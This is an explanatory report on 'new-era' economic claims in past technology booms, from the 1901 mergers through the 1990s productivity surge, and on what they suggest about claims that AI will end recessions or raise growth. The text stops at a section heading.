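# New-era economic claims in past technology booms and what they teach about AI optimism

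## What a new-era claim is and how growth is measured

A new-era claim is a claim that new technology has made an old economic regularity or limit stop applying. In most of the large technology booms since the 1840s, some investors, engineers and economists have argued that recessions would stop, that growth would settle at a higher rate, or that shares would be worth more than any earlier generation had thought sensible to pay. People have made such claims about railways, electricity, nuclear power, computers and the internet, and they now make them about artificial intelligence (AI).

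The definition covers an 1845 investor's belief that there could never be too many railways, but not ordinary optimism, such as expecting a railway to make money.

### Where the claims come from

In the best-known account, *Irrational Exuberance* (2005), the economist Robert Shiller argues that "new era" theories become popular mostly because of what is happening in the markets, rather than through disinterested study of their merits. Something outside the market, perhaps a new technology, first lifts share prices. News of the rise excites people, who pass on stories that would justify it. The stories draw in more buyers, many of whom doubt the shares are worth the price but envy the gains of others, and their buying lifts prices again. Shiller defines a bubble as this feedback loop, while this report uses the term for a rise in asset prices well beyond what later earnings justify, followed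 by a collapse. A study guide to the book, Elearnmarkets' *Irrational Exuberance*, adds that people in such periods typically believe the future has become less uncertain than the past, and that reporters often supply the theory after prices have moved.

This explains why a theory spreads, but not whether it is true. A reporter looking for a reason why shares have doubled may find a correct one. Shiller seems to accept this. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *They called him "Mr. Bubble"*, he thinks such stories persuade partly because they contain some truth.

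Other economists also doubt the psychological explanation. Barsky and De Long (1989), in *Bull and Bear Markets in the Twentieth Century*, argue that the century's big market swings came from investors responding to what they thought were real shifts, not from irrational fads. The dispute is hard to settle with price data because, as White (2006) explains in *Bubbles and Busts*, no statistical test can distinguish a bubble from a market responding to some real factor that the economist left out. So it is more useful to ask what later happened to recessions, productivity and profits than what investors were feeling.

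### Noyes and the boom of 1901

The phrase "New Era" is closely tied to Alexander Dana Noyes, a journalist who began covering Wall Street in 1884 and later became financial editor of the *New York Times*. In a 1938 memoir, Noyes wrote that speculators in 1901 had assumed that "old rules and principles and precedent of finance were obsolete", and that people could safely do things that had once been dangerous. He added that 1901 differed from 1929 only in that no college professors had preached the illusion as economics (quoted in Bachman, *Noyes, Alexander Dana (1862-1945)*). One professor who did so in 1929 was Charles Amos Dice, who published a book that year arguing that shares had moved to a permanently higher level (reader's notes in Novel Investor, *New Levels in the Stock Market by Charles Amos Dice*).

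Mergers caused most of the excitement among investors in 1901. Promoters bought competing manufacturers, combined them into one company and sold its shares to the public. *Toward Rational Exuberance*, a history of the American stock market, counts 185 of these combinations by 1900, with about a third of all the capital in American manufacturing. Early in 1901 the banker J. P. Morgan formed the largest combination, United States Steel, with a capitalisation of $1.4 billion, when the federal government's annual budget was about $350 million.

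A federal commissioner later added up the value of the companies inside US Steel and got about $700 million. Critics called the other half "watered stock", meaning shares with no assets behind them. Morgan's side answered that the combined company's scale would let it earn more than its parts had separately, and that the price should reflect those future profits. But analysts at the time commonly treated an industrial share as fully valued at ten times the current year's earnings, and regarded anything beyond that year as guesswork.

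People also talked a lot about new machines. TraderPlanet's summary of Shiller's chapter on the period mentions the first transatlantic radio transmission and predictions of 150-mile-an-hour trains and of phonographs that would sell goods in shops. But the argument for paying more for shares was based on scale and weaker competition, so 1901 fits the definition of a new-era claim only loosely. It belongs here because the reasoning was the same: something had changed, so the old rule no longer applied.

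The optimists of 1901 were mostly right about US Steel, which was solidly profitable for decades apart from a bad stretch in 1903 and 1904. People who bought the market as a whole did worse. By Shiller's figures, the ratio of share prices to their ten-year average earnings rose 43% in eleven months to reach 25.2 in June 1901. There was no immediate crash. Investors earned a mediocre 3.4% a year after inflation over the next five years and 4.4% a year over the next ten. Prices then sank, and by June 1920 the market had lost 67% of its real value.

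Satell (2026), in *The AI "New Era" Illusion*, quotes Noyes as a warning about AI and writes that the exuberance of 1901 led directly to the banking panic of 1907. "Directly" seems too strong, because the panic came six years later and people who forecast a general crisis in 1901 and again in 1903 were wrong. American bankers had come to believe that a panic like those of 1873 and 1893 could not happen again, because the country now had the gold standard, consolidated industries and far stronger banks. That belief was proved wrong in October 1907, when depositors were queuing outside nearly every trust company in New York. The panic did not disprove Morgan's argument about steel profits.

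### Six kinds of claim

Six new-era claims recur often enough to examine separately:

- Recessions are over. The economy may grow fast or slowly, but it will no longer shrink from time to time.
- Productivity growth has risen for good. Output per hour will go on rising faster than it used to.
- Old share valuations no longer apply. Prices that once signalled danger are now reasonable.
- Demand will fill any capacity. Firms can't overbuild, because users will turn up for whatever they build.
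- One cheap input brings abundance. If energy, say, or intelligence costs almost nothing, everything made with it will become cheap too.
- Growth will keep accelerating. The growth rate will itself go on rising.

People who believe one new-era claim tend to believe several. According to White, optimists in both the 1920s and the 1990s thought that new technology and better organisation were raising productivity, that higher productivity was raising company earnings, and that these earnings justified the large volume of new shares. They also thought the economy had become less risky. This reasoning contains at least three separate claims, and any of them can be false while the others are true.

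Productivity can rise without making shareholders rich, because competition may pass the gains to customers. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) raises the possibility that the companies building AI models and data centres could disappoint their investors while the firms that use AI prosper. Overbuilding can also ruin investors who are right about a technology's importance. American railways in the nineteenth century became a foundation of the economy, as their promoters had said they would, but builders laid more track than there was demand for at the time, many lines went bankrupt, and a financial panic followed in 1873.

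Faster growth does not need a spectacular invention either. Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, points out that radical new technologies did not drive the great productivity boom after the Second World War, and that the later boom from information technology faded disappointingly early.

The claims have some logical connections. Faster growth would justify higher share prices if enough of the proceeds reached shareholders, a condition people overlook in a boom. An economy whose growth kept accelerating would almost certainly have rising productivity growth.

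### Productivity and growth accounting

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. If a bakery's staff bake 1,000 loaves in 50 hours, their productivity is 20 loaves an hour. If they bake 20.4 loaves an hour the next year, it has grown by 2%. For a whole economy, statisticians add up the value of output at constant prices, so that inflation doesn't count as growth.

Output per hour can rise because people have better methods or simply because they have more equipment. Growth accounting is a way to separate the two. It splits the growth of output into contributions from labour, capital (machines, buildings, software) and a remainder called total factor productivity, or TFP:

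growth of output = α × growth of capital + (1 − α) × growth of hours worked + growth of TFP

Here α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, often taken to be about one third. The formula assumes that capital and labour each earn what they add to output, and that doubling both would double output.

Suppose output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 4% and hours worked by 1%. Capital contributes a third of 4, or about 1.3 points, and labour contributes two thirds of 1, or about 0.7. That leaves 1 point for TFP. Labour productivity grew by 2% (3% more output, 1% more hours), and half of that came from TFP. The other half came from capital deepening, which is growth in capital per hour worked. Capital per hour grew by 3%, and a third of that is 1 point.

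This matters in an investment boom because heavy spending on railways or data centres can raise labour productivity through capital deepening alone, and that contribution fades when the spending does. A rise in TFP is stronger, though imperfect, evidence that people have found a better way of doing things. Nobody observes TFP directly. It is whatever remains after the subtraction, so it also includes measurement errors and improvements unrelated to machines, such as Morgan's economies of scale, if they were real.

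The business cycle, the irregular alternation of expansion and recession in a whole economy, also makes short-run figures harder to interpret. After major American panics in 1837, 1857, 1873 and 1893, the next came in 1907, six years earlier than some observers had expected from an apparent twenty-year rhythm.

Recoveries are easy to mistake for new eras. If an economy with a trend growth rate of 2% shrinks by 2% in one year, it must then grow by about 4% a year to return to its old path within two years. Growth measured from the low point will therefore be twice the normal rate. The illusion is stronger with company profits, which swing much more than output. Shiller notes that the real earnings of large American companies more than doubled in the five years to 1997, which looked like a break with the past, but earnings had been depressed in 1992. They had more than quadrupled between 1921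 and 1926, also after a severe recession. In Shiller's view, the history of earnings made a reversal the more reasonable forecast in 2000.

### Level effects and growth effects

A technology that permanently raises output may speed up growth only temporarily. If a technology makes the economy 10% more productive once everyone has adopted it, and adoption takes ten years, growth will be about one percentage point higher in each of those years, say 3% instead of 2%. Growth then returns to 2%, though the economy stays 10% larger than it would have been. This one-time rise in output is called a level effect, as opposed to a growth effect, which is a lasting rise in the rate at which output grows.

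For the first ten years, the level effect and a permanent extra point of growth produce practically the same numbers. After fifty years, the economy is still 10% larger than it would have been without the technology if the effect was on the level, but about 63% larger if growth rose permanently. Projecting the early years forward is the standard case of overextrapolation, which means extending a trend after the conditions that produced it have ended. Here the condition was that some people had yet to adopt the technology.

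Early statistics can't distinguish a level effect from a growth effect, so the argument has to be about how the technology affects the economy. Optimists usually appeal to general-purpose technologies, such as steam, electricity or computing, which most industries use and which prompt further inventions. If each invention leads to others, one level effect may follow another for a long time, and the result would look much like a growth effect.

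During the internet boom, an interviewee in CFO, a magazine for finance executives, gave a good reply to this. He or she said that nearly every decade of American history outside the world wars had a really important transformation, and that each fuelled growth while people were adopting it, "and then it's done". If so, the ordinary growth rate already includes a steady supply of transforming technologies, and a new one raises the rate only if it is bigger than its predecessors or comes in addition to them. That seems right, though a new technology could still be bigger.

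Estimates for AI often come as level effects. Satell cites one by the economist Daron Acemoglu, a gain in TFP of 0.66% over ten years, which is less than a tenth of a point a year while it lasts. Other forecasters expect growth rates that no rich country has ever sustained. Doubling times make the distance between such forecasts easier to see. An economy that grows at a steady rate g doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years:

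| Annual growth | Years to double | Size after 35 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 2 |
| 3% | 23 | 2.8 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 28 |
| 30% | 2.6 | about 9,700 |

Most arguments about whether productivity growth has permanently risen are about a change roughly the size of the step from 2% to 3%. People who expect growth to keep accelerating predict rates like the one in the last row.

The next table lists the claims that people pressed hardest in each boom.

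| Boom | What was new | Main kinds of claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1840s railways | Steam railways | Demand will fill any capacity |
| 1901 | Industrial mergers, with electricity and radio in the background | Old share valuations no longer apply; recessions are over (as a belief that panics could not return) |
| 1920s | Cars, radio, household electricity | Recessions are over; productivity growth has risen for good; old share valuations no longer apply |
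| 1950s and 1960s | Television, nuclear power, early computers | Recessions are over; old share valuations no longer apply; one cheap input brings abundance |
| 1990s | Personal computers, the internet | Recessions are over; productivity growth has risen for good; old share valuations no longer apply; demand will fill any capacity |
| AI | Large AI models and the data centres that run them | Productivity growth has risen for good; demand will fill any capacity; one cheap input brings abundance; growth will keep accelerating |

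## The claim that recessions are over

In four of the six booms in that table, prominent people believed that recessions were over. The version of this claim that depends most on technology is about information. It goes roughly like this:

1. Firms learn about changes in demand late, so they sometimes make more than they can sell.
2. Unsold goods pile up, and firms then cut production below sales to work off the pile. They lay people off, those people spend less, and a slowdown turns into a recession.
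3. New technology shows firms much sooner what customers are buying.
4. Stocks of unsold goods therefore swing less, and production stays close to sales.
5. So recessions fade away.

Suppose a manufacturer sells 100 washing machines a month and likes to keep a month's sales in the warehouse. Sales drop to 90, but the manager finds out only at the end of the month, after the factory has made another 100. The warehouse now holds 110 machines and the manager wants 90. If sales stay at 90, the factory has to cut production to 70 to reach that level within a month, so a 10% fall in sales leads to a 30% fall in production. If the manager had known at once, the factory would have made 80 in the first month and 90 after that. If the firm had also needed only half a month's stock, it would have made 85 in its worst month.

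Better information and leaner inventories help a good deal. But production still falls because sales have fallen, and nothing in the first four steps explains why sales would stop falling. The fifth step follows only if we also assume that recessions come mainly from firms' mistakes about inventories, and not from a drop in what people and businesses want, or can afford, to buy.

### Hoover's committee

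The Committee on Recent Economic Changes (1929) gave an early and very full statement of the argument. Herbert Hoover chaired the committee as Secretary of Commerce and was president by the time its report came out. Its members included the president of the American Federation of Labor and the chairman of General Electric.

The committee found no serious cyclical fluctuations between 1922 and 1929, only minor recessions in 1924 and 1927. It credited this largely to better control of stocks. Manufacturers, wholesalers and retailers had once each built up their own stocks, which led to shutdowns and unemployment when demand fell. Firms now kept more accurate records of consumption and could anticipate demand, so goods flowed more evenly. The committee also credited advertising, which developed demand in advance. It thought that research and growing skill "well may make complete control of the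 economic system a possibility".

Time magazine was a little unfair to write that "1929 and All's Well" was almost the gist of the report. The committee began by observing that each generation believes it is on the verge of a new economic era, and said that the longer it deliberated, the less new the 1920s looked. Instalment selling, chain stores and "hand-to-mouth" buying (ordering little and often) were old practices that had spread faster. The committee also worried that people were putting their savings and much borrowed money into shares, and said it could not yet measure the consequences. It warned that if enough money moved from production to speculation, this would destroy the economy's balance for everyone.

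The economist Wesley Mitchell, who wrote the closing chapter of the same survey, was more careful still. He directed research at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the private organisation that dates American recessions. In his chapter, *A Review*, Mitchell (1929) compared the business cycle of 1924 to 1927 with those before the First World War, using series such as pig iron output, factory employment, imports and bank clearings. Among the series whose full rise and fall could be compared, only wholesale prices had swung more than their pre-war average, and by just half a point. The calm was real, but it dated only from 1924, and Mitchell would not say that anyone had "ironed out" the business cycle.

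Mitchell then listed the conditions for prosperity to last. Consumers' incomes had to grow fast enough to buy the rising output, credit had to stay in line with business earnings, and share prices could not rise faster than likely profits. Firms also had to avoid building new equipment too fast. Only one condition concerned inventories, which firms had to keep in line with sales.

The chapter went to press in March 1929, and a recession began in August, two months before the stock market crash. By 1933 American output had fallen by more than a quarter and about a quarter of the workforce had no job. Thousands of banks failed, and people who had lost their savings or their wages stopped buying, which good stockroom records could do very little to prevent.

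### The 1960s

The claim returned in the 1960s with different premises. The American economy began expanding in February 1961 and continued to expand for almost nine years. Zarnowitz (1972), in *The Business Cycle Today*, recalls that economists seriously questioned the survival of the business cycle only after this expansion outlasted most of their forecasts. In April 1967, participants at an international conference discussed the question "Is the Business Cycle Obsolete?" They generally answered no, but agreed that declines in output had become smaller and shorter. In many countries the cycle had largely become an alternation between faster and slower growth.

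The claim was based on figures showing that American recessions had become shorter. The NBER counted 22 between 1854 and 1945, with an average length of 20 months. The four between 1948 and 1961 averaged ten months.

Economists mostly attributed the change to institutions. Unemployment insurance and income taxes cushioned household spending when output fell. Deposit insurance had stopped bank runs, and since 1946 the federal government had accepted responsibility for keeping employment high. Zarnowitz adds that the expectation of steady growth may itself have helped, since confident people keep spending. These explanations gave technology little role, and many economists thought their own profession, rather than engineers, had ended the old pattern of recessions. This was therefore a new-era claim only in a loose sense.

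Arthur Okun, who had chaired President Johnson's Council of Economic Advisers, wrote in 1970 that economists now generally considered recessions preventable, like plane crashes and unlike hurricanes. He added that air crashes still happened, and that it was not clear anyone had the wisdom or ability to eliminate recessions. People often quote his comparison as an example of hubris, despite this qualification.

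Gross (2004), in *The Revenge Of The Business Cycle*, notes that a recession began almost immediately after the conference papers came out as a book in 1969. At an NBER meeting in September 1970, Paul Samuelson compared the old business cycle to a dinosaur and the new one to a lizard. Solomon Fabricant, another economist there, preferred to compare the new one to a caged tiger, which is less dangerous than a loose one but still dangerous.

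Fabricant's comparison has held up better. Gordon (1986), in the *Introduction* to a book on American business cycles, quotes another Samuelson remark from this period, that the NBER had "worked itself out of one of its first jobs". Severe recessions followed in 1974–75 and 1981–82, and the second was the deepest since the war by almost any measure.

Business cycles did become milder after the Second World War, but perhaps only half as much as people thought in the 1960s. On the conventional figures, the variance of output around its trend was about 70% higher before the war than after it. In 1986 the economist Christina Romer argued that much of this difference came from how statisticians had constructed the older series. Diebold and Rudebusch (2001), in *Five Questions about Business Cycles*, reviewed the dispute and found that volatility fell by 20 to 30% even in Romer's rebuilt series.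 They also found that post-war expansions were significantly longer and contractions significantly shorter when they used the NBER's dates, while with Romer's dates only the expansions had lengthened.

### The 1990s version

Computers revived the information argument. In the summer of 1997 the political scientist Steven Weber published an article in *Foreign Affairs* called "The End of the Business Cycle?" Its thesis, according to a summary on the website of the technology research firm Cutter, was that "the waves of the business cycle are becoming ripples". Weber attributed this to better government policy, globalisation, changes in employment, advances in information technology and the growth of emerging markets. According to the German weekly Jungle World, the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* soon ran a leading article on the debate headlined "At the End of the Cycles".

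Weber still allowed for ripples, and his title had a question mark, but others went further. Monthly Review's *The New Economy* cites a *Wall Street Journal* article from the last day of 1999 as an example of the view that the new economy had weakened the business cycle, if not eliminated it. Around the same time, the commentator Ben Wattenberg said the American economy had become so diverse that a slump in one region or industry no longer dragged down the whole. If that continued, he argued, the country would stay out of "negative territory", ending the business cycle as people knew it. According to Gross, *Business Week* had already decided in the mid-1990s that it no longer needed to print a weekly index designed to warn of recessions.

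Victor Zarnowitz, who had edited the papers from the 1970 meeting, was still studying recessions and did not believe any of this. In *Has the Business Cycle Been Abolished?*, Zarnowitz (1998) observes that long expansions have repeatedly led to forecasts of self-perpetuating prosperity, which have always proved wrong eventually. Forecasters predict few of the peaks, and most peaks become publicly known only after long delays. A lack of recession forecasts is therefore poor evidence that no recession is coming.

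A year later, Zarnowitz (1999), in *Theory and History Behind Business Cycles*, answered each of seven arguments for a recession-free economy. Two of them concern technology. The first is that advances in computing would by themselves make the economy more stable. Zarnowitz objected that raising productivity and steadying the economy are different things, and that people who promised both had given no reason why one should lead to the other. Technology had also been improving throughout the history of recessions.

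Zarnowitz saw some truth in the second argument, about inventories. Firms had adopted just-in-time systems, in which parts arrive shortly before a factory needs them, and stocks had fallen relative to sales during the 1990s. But the yearly changes in those stocks were about as volatile as ever.

In Zarnowitz's own theory, profits, investment and credit rise and fall together. High profits encourage firms to borrow and build, which raises demand and profits further, until costs catch up or the new capacity exceeds demand. Inventories can make the resulting fall worse, but it would happen even without them. On this account, a technology boom is a likely starting point for a recession because it raises investment and expectations at the same time.

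### Had computers tamed inventories?

The optimists had some evidence for their claim. From the mid-1980s until 2007, the American economy was unusually calm, and economists call this period the Great Moderation. Gross domestic product, the economy's total output, fell in 18% of quarters before 1984. It fell in only 7% of quarters between then and 2002, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas.

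The economists Margaret McConnell and Gabriel Perez-Quiros, who dated the start of the calm to early 1984, suspected that inventories were the reason. Two years later they set out the full case with James Kahn in *On the Causes of the Increased Stability of the U.S. Economy* (Kahn, McConnell and Perez-Quiros 2002). The standard deviation of quarterly GDP growth, which measures how far growth typically differs from its average, fell from 4.8 percentage points in 1969–83 to 2.2 points in 1984–2000, with growth expressed as an annual rate. Volatility fell most clearly in durable goods, such as cars and machinery. These make up only about a fifth of GDP, but when the three economists recalculated GDP as if durable goods had stayed as volatile as before, more than two thirds of the decline in volatility disappeared.

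They then compared what manufacturers of durable goods produced with what they sold. The standard deviation of output growth fell by more than half, while that of sales growth fell by about a fifth. If customers had simply become steadier, the two should have fallen by similar amounts. Before 1984 output had swung 1.7 times as much as sales, and afterwards the two swung about equally, which is step 4 of the argument in real data. Stocks of durable goods also fell by roughly 30% relative to sales in less than twenty years, and changes in stocks became a better guide to future sales, as one would expect if firms could see further ahead.

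Kahn and colleagues also considered whether the Federal Reserve deserved the credit. In their model, a central bank that fights inflation harder steadies prices but barely changes the ratio of output swings to sales swings. Better information lowers that ratio even if economic shocks are as large as before.

In *Has the Business Cycle Changed and Why?*, James Stock and Mark Watson (2003) reached a different conclusion from a wider set of figures. They examined 168 economic series and found that the calm had spread almost everywhere, including to employment, house-building and inflation. They thought a sudden break around 1984 fitted the data better than a gradual trend. The inventory theory does not easily explain a sudden break, since firms took many years to adopt computers.

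Stock and Watson's more fundamental objection came from separating the shocks that hit the economy from how the economy responds to them. If the inventory theory is right, the same drop in sales should now cause a smaller drop in production. They found that the economy's response had changed somewhat, but not nearly enough to account for the calm. The shocks themselves had become smaller. They estimated that better monetary policy explained 10 to 25% of the improvement, milder swings in productivity and commodity prices another 20 to 30%, and unidentified good luck the remaining 40 to 60%.

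"Luck" here is whatever the known causes don't explain, much like TFP in growth accounting. Stock and Watson infer it from the smaller errors in their forecasting equations. But firms with better information would also make fewer surprising moves, so some of the luck may be an effect of technology. The policy explanation is also incomplete. The Congressional Research Service's *Why Has the Economy Become Less Volatile?* points out that economists usually credit better policy with longer expansions and shallower recessions, but growth had also become steadier from one quarter to the next.

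The inventory theory seems right about durable goods but too limited to explain the whole economy. The cause matters a great deal for forecasting because gains from better inventory management are more likely to last than gains from luck.

### Cisco and 2008

Postrel wrote in the *New York Times* in January 2001 that output fluctuated less than it used to (*The roots of stable expansion extend well beyond the Greenspan era*, 2001). This was true, but a recession still began that March.

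Professional forecasters had missed both the downturn and the recovery. Gross reports that in the last quarter of 2000, the 36 forecasters in a regular Philadelphia Fed survey expected the economy to grow at a 3.3% rate the next quarter, but it shrank by 0.6%. A year later, they expected almost no growth in the first quarter of 2002, but growth was 5%.

The downturn surprised many business leaders, including John Chambers, the chief executive of Cisco, which made much of the equipment that directs internet traffic. Cisco was as likely as any company to have the information that the argument requires. Its managers could see orders as they came in, and Chambers often said that the company could close its books within a day. In the spring of 2001, its sales fell by about 30% from the previous quarter, and in May it wrote off about $2.2 billion of inventory, mostly parts it no longer expected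 to use.

Cisco's order data were accurate, but orders overstated demand. Components had been scarce in 2000, so customers ordered more than they needed, or placed the same order with several suppliers and planned to cancel the extras. Cisco's managers saw a long queue of orders and secured more parts. Many of the customers were also young telecommunications firms spending their investors' money, and they stopped paying when the investors stopped funding them. Cisco could not have predicted from faster order reports how long investors would stay enthusiastic.

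One company's mistake doesn't refute a claim about the whole economy. The 2001 recession was also mild and lasted eight months, as one would expect if inventories now played a smaller part in recessions. But much of the excess that year was not inventory. The historian Robert Brenner, in the London Review of Books (2003), blamed the recession on a huge mass of superfluous plant and equipment left over from the boom. A firm deciding whether to build a factory or lay a cable needs to know what demand will be in five years, and this morning's sales figures help only a little with that.

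The recession that began in December 2007 was a much harsher test. It lasted 18 months, longer than any other since the 1930s. Output fell by about 4% and unemployment reached 10%. The recession began with falling house prices and the resulting bank losses, and it became severe when frightened lenders stopped lending. Inventory systems mostly worked as intended, letting managers see sales collapsing and quickly cut their orders. This may have prevented larger piles of unsold goods, but each cancelled order also reduced a supplier's sales.

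### Milder recessions and no recessions

The recessions of 2001 and 2008 don't show that the earlier calm was an illusion. The expansion that began in 2009 lasted until the pandemic of 2020 and was the longest in the American record. People who said that recessions had become rarer were right, but they were wrong to conclude that recessions were over.

The mistake is easy to make because a fairly small change in volatility has a large effect on how often output falls. If growth follows a bell curve, the chance that output is lower than a year earlier is Φ(−m/s), where m is average growth, s is its standard deviation and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve lying below x. The first two columns of figures below come from Stock and Watson, and the last follows from the formula.

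| Period | Average yearly growth | Standard deviation | Implied share of the time that output is below its level a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–69 | 4.3% | 2.0 points | 2% |
| 1970–79 | 3.2% | 2.7 points | 12% |
| 1980–89 | 2.9% | 2.6 points | 13% |
| 1990–2001 | 3.0% | 1.5 points | 2% |

Between the 1970s and the 1990s, swings in growth shrank by a little under half, and the implied share of time in decline fell by about four fifths, to 2%. At that rate, someone could easily go ten years without seeing a decline and conclude that declines no longer happened. The implied share was also 2% in the 1960s, when growth was faster and the swings were larger than in the 1990s. When growth slowed and the swings widened in the 1970s, recessions came back.

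The bell curve also understates the risk of a deep recession. In the middle of 2009, American output was about 4% lower than a year before. A bell curve based on the figures for 1990–2001 implies that a fall that large should happen less than once in a hundred thousand years, but it happened within eight years of the end of the sample. The calm years contained no banking crisis, so they gave almost no information about how bad one would be. Projecting them forward was overextrapolation because it assumed that the banking system would stay intact.

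### Is anyone saying this about AI?

Few people of any weight seem to be. AI optimists mostly promise faster growth or cheap intelligence, not an economy that never shrinks.

Some people still believed recently that recessions were over, but their belief rested on central banks. Achuthan (2019), in *Business Cycle's Demise Greatly Exaggerated*, reports that the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya told CNBC not to expect "any form of meaningful contraction". He based this on the large-scale bond buying with which central banks had responded to the 2008 financial crisis. A recession began in February 2020, though nobody could fairly be blamed for failing to foresee the pandemic.

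Someone could easily make the old argument about AI. Software that forecasts demand and adjusts orders automatically would be a better version of what Hoover's committee admired, and it might well make production steadier. But if it learned from orders placed during a boom, it would have the same problem as Cisco's managers. It also would not stop banks from lending too much or companies from building too many data centres.

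AI could end recessions simply by raising growth so much that shocks would no longer make output fall. Some forecasters expect explosive growth of roughly 20 to 30% a year. The 2008 crisis took yearly growth from about 3% to about −4%, a drop of seven points. The same drop in an economy growing at 20% would leave growth at 13%. This assumes that shocks would stay the same size, which is doubtful because such an economy would presumably invest a very large share of its income, and investment is the most volatile kind of spending. A sudden slowdown from 20% to 13% could also bankrupt many firms that had borrowed expecting 20% growth, even though it would not count as a recession.

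## The 1990s claim that productivity growth had risen for good

Optimists in the 1990s had much better evidence about productivity than about recessions. American output per hour had grown slowly since the early 1970s, even as companies bought large numbers of computers. At the end of 1995 it began to grow about twice as fast, and it did so for nine years before growth fell back to roughly its old rate.

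The table below compares the figures economists had at the time with the revised official figures. All are yearly growth rates of output per hour in American businesses other than farms. The early figures for the 1990s come from Gordon's *Has the "New Economy" Rendered the Productivity Slowdown Obsolete?* (1999) and Oliner and Sichel's *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000). Those for later years come from two Bureau of Labor Statistics publications, *Productivity growth in 2005* (2006) and *Nonfarm business sector labor productivity grew 1.9 percent in 2019*.

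| Period | As it looked at the time | Revised figures |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–95 | 1.1% (mid-1999) | about 1.5% |
| 1995–99 | 2.2% (mid-1999), 2.7% (early 2000) | 2.7% |
| 1995–2004 | 2.9% (early 2006) | 3.1% |
| 2005–19 | 1.4% (early 2020, for 2007–19) | 1.4% |

The acceleration was real, and the revisions have made it look larger. Nine years of 3.1% annual growth instead of 1.5% left output per hour about 15% higher than it would have been at the old rate. With hindsight, this looks like a one-time rise in the level of productivity rather than a lasting rise in its growth rate. If growth of 3.1% had continued until 2019, output per hour that year would have been about 28% higher than it was. Gordon and Sayed (2024) call the 2010s the slowest decade on record for American productivity growth, at 1.1% a year.

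### Greenspan's judgement

Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 1987 to 2006, suspected that productivity growth had risen before the increase appeared in the figures. In the autumn of 1996, unemployment was just above 5%, and most economists expected wages and then prices to rise faster. Several of Greenspan's colleagues wanted to raise interest rates, but he used a mostly arithmetical argument to persuade them to wait.

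In the mid-1990s, Greenspan thought the official figures understated productivity growth. If hourly pay rises by 4% and output per hour by 1%, the labour cost of each unit rises by about 3%. If firms then raise prices by only 2%, their profit margins should shrink. But margins were healthy and prices were rising slowly, so at least one of the official numbers had to be wrong. If output per hour was really growing by 2% or more, pay could rise by 4% without pushing up inflation, and interest rates could stay where they were.

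The Fed's staff also split the productivity figures by industry. Output per hour in many service businesses had apparently been falling for years, even though they were profitable and had bought many computers. Greenspan found the decline implausible. More likely, statisticians had trouble measuring what a bank or a law firm produces.

The Fed raised its main rate by only a quarter of a point in 1997, cut it in 1998 and did not begin a series of increases until June 1999. Unemployment fell to about 4%, and inflation excluding food and energy stayed below 3%. Millions of people had jobs they might not have had under a more cautious chairman.

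Later revisions support Greenspan's doubts about the data. The St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog compares productivity growth for 1989 to 1995 as reported in September 1996 with today's figures for the same years. The growth reported then was much weaker than the 1.51% a year in the current official series. Income data also suggested that the official figures understated growth. In principle, total output should be the same whether it is measured by spending or by income, but Oliner and Sichel estimated that the income measure had grown about half a point a year faster since 1995 than the published measure, which used spending.

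The argument suggested that productivity growth was higher than reported, but it did not show that growth had risen. If statisticians had understated growth by a similar amount every year since the 1970s, there was no new reason for inflation to stay low. In the revised figures, productivity growth was 2.1% in 1996 and 1.9% in 1997, and it passed 3% only in 1998. Most of the acceleration was still to come when Greenspan made the decision, so he probably had some luck.

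By May 1999 Greenspan was claiming more. In a speech that Gordon quotes, he attributed some of the recent acceleration to a "still developing, shift in our economic landscape". This was still cautious, but it was about the future in a way that the 1996 judgement was not. The Fed's committee meets about every six weeks and can reverse a mistake, but a government that counts on the shift in a ten-year budget needs it to last that long.

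### Making computers and using them

Computers can raise a country's productivity in two ways. First, a manufacturer that builds a better computer with the same workers and materials raises its total factor productivity (TFP). The measured gain can be very large because statisticians count a computer with twice the power as roughly two of the old ones. Second, a bank that buys the computer gives its staff more equipment to work with, which is capital deepening. The bank's own TFP rises only if it gets more out of the computer than an ordinary investment would have returned, perhaps by reorganising the work.

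Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel of the Federal Reserve Board measured both effects in 2000, as did Dale Jorgenson of Harvard and Kevin Stiroh of the New York Fed in *Raising the Speed Limit*.

Oliner and Sichel estimated the gain from using computers by multiplying the growth rate of the country's stock of computers by the share of business income that came from them. In 1991–95, the stock of hardware grew by 17.5% a year and accounted for 1.4% of income, adding about 0.25 percentage points to annual growth. In 1996–99, it grew by 36% a year and accounted for 1.8% of income, adding about 0.6 points.

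Nobody can observe that income share. Oliner and Sichel inferred it by assuming that every kind of capital earns the same return after costs, about 4% in 1997. A personal computer also lost about 30% of its value that year through depreciation and another 34% because computer prices were falling, so it had to earn 68% of its value to be worth owning. The assumption is reasonable if managers are sensible, but using it means assuming that computers were worth buying. If companies had bought them out of enthusiasm and left them idle, the calculation would still have credited them with earning 68% of their value, and the shortfall would have appeared as weak TFP elsewhere.

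The next table shows how each pair explained why productivity grew faster in the second half of the 1990s than in the first. Jorgenson and Stiroh's main figures stop in 1998 and use a broader definition of output.

| Contribution to the rise (percentage points a year) | Oliner and Sichel | Jorgenson and Stiroh |
|---|---|---|
| More capital per hour | 0.50 (0.46 of it information technology) | 0.49 |
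| TFP in making information technology | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| TFP in the rest of the economy | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Skills and experience of workers | −0.13 | −0.12 |
| Total rise | 1.05 | 1.00 |

Oliner and Sichel concluded that using information technology and making computers, including the chips inside them, accounted for about two thirds of the acceleration. The internet had added very little to productivity by then. They took a generous estimate of all online sales in 1999, $135 billion, and assumed that selling online saved a tenth of the cost. That implied a saving of about $15 billion, or 0.2% of business output, spread over four years.

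Jorgenson and Stiroh found a larger rise in TFP growth outside the computer industry, from 0.11 to 0.55 of a percentage point. They said they could not tell, without better industry data, whether this was the broad transformation that enthusiasts were describing or unrelated progress in other industries. The data they had were discouraging, because finance and other services had invested heavily in computers and their productivity was still growing slowly.

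Oliner and Sichel suspected that a sizable part of the productivity gain would persist for several years. Jorgenson and Stiroh thought its persistence would depend on how quickly computers kept improving. Computer prices had fallen by about 15% a year in 1990–95 and by 28% a year in 1995–98, but they might not keep falling at the faster rate.

### Gordon's objection

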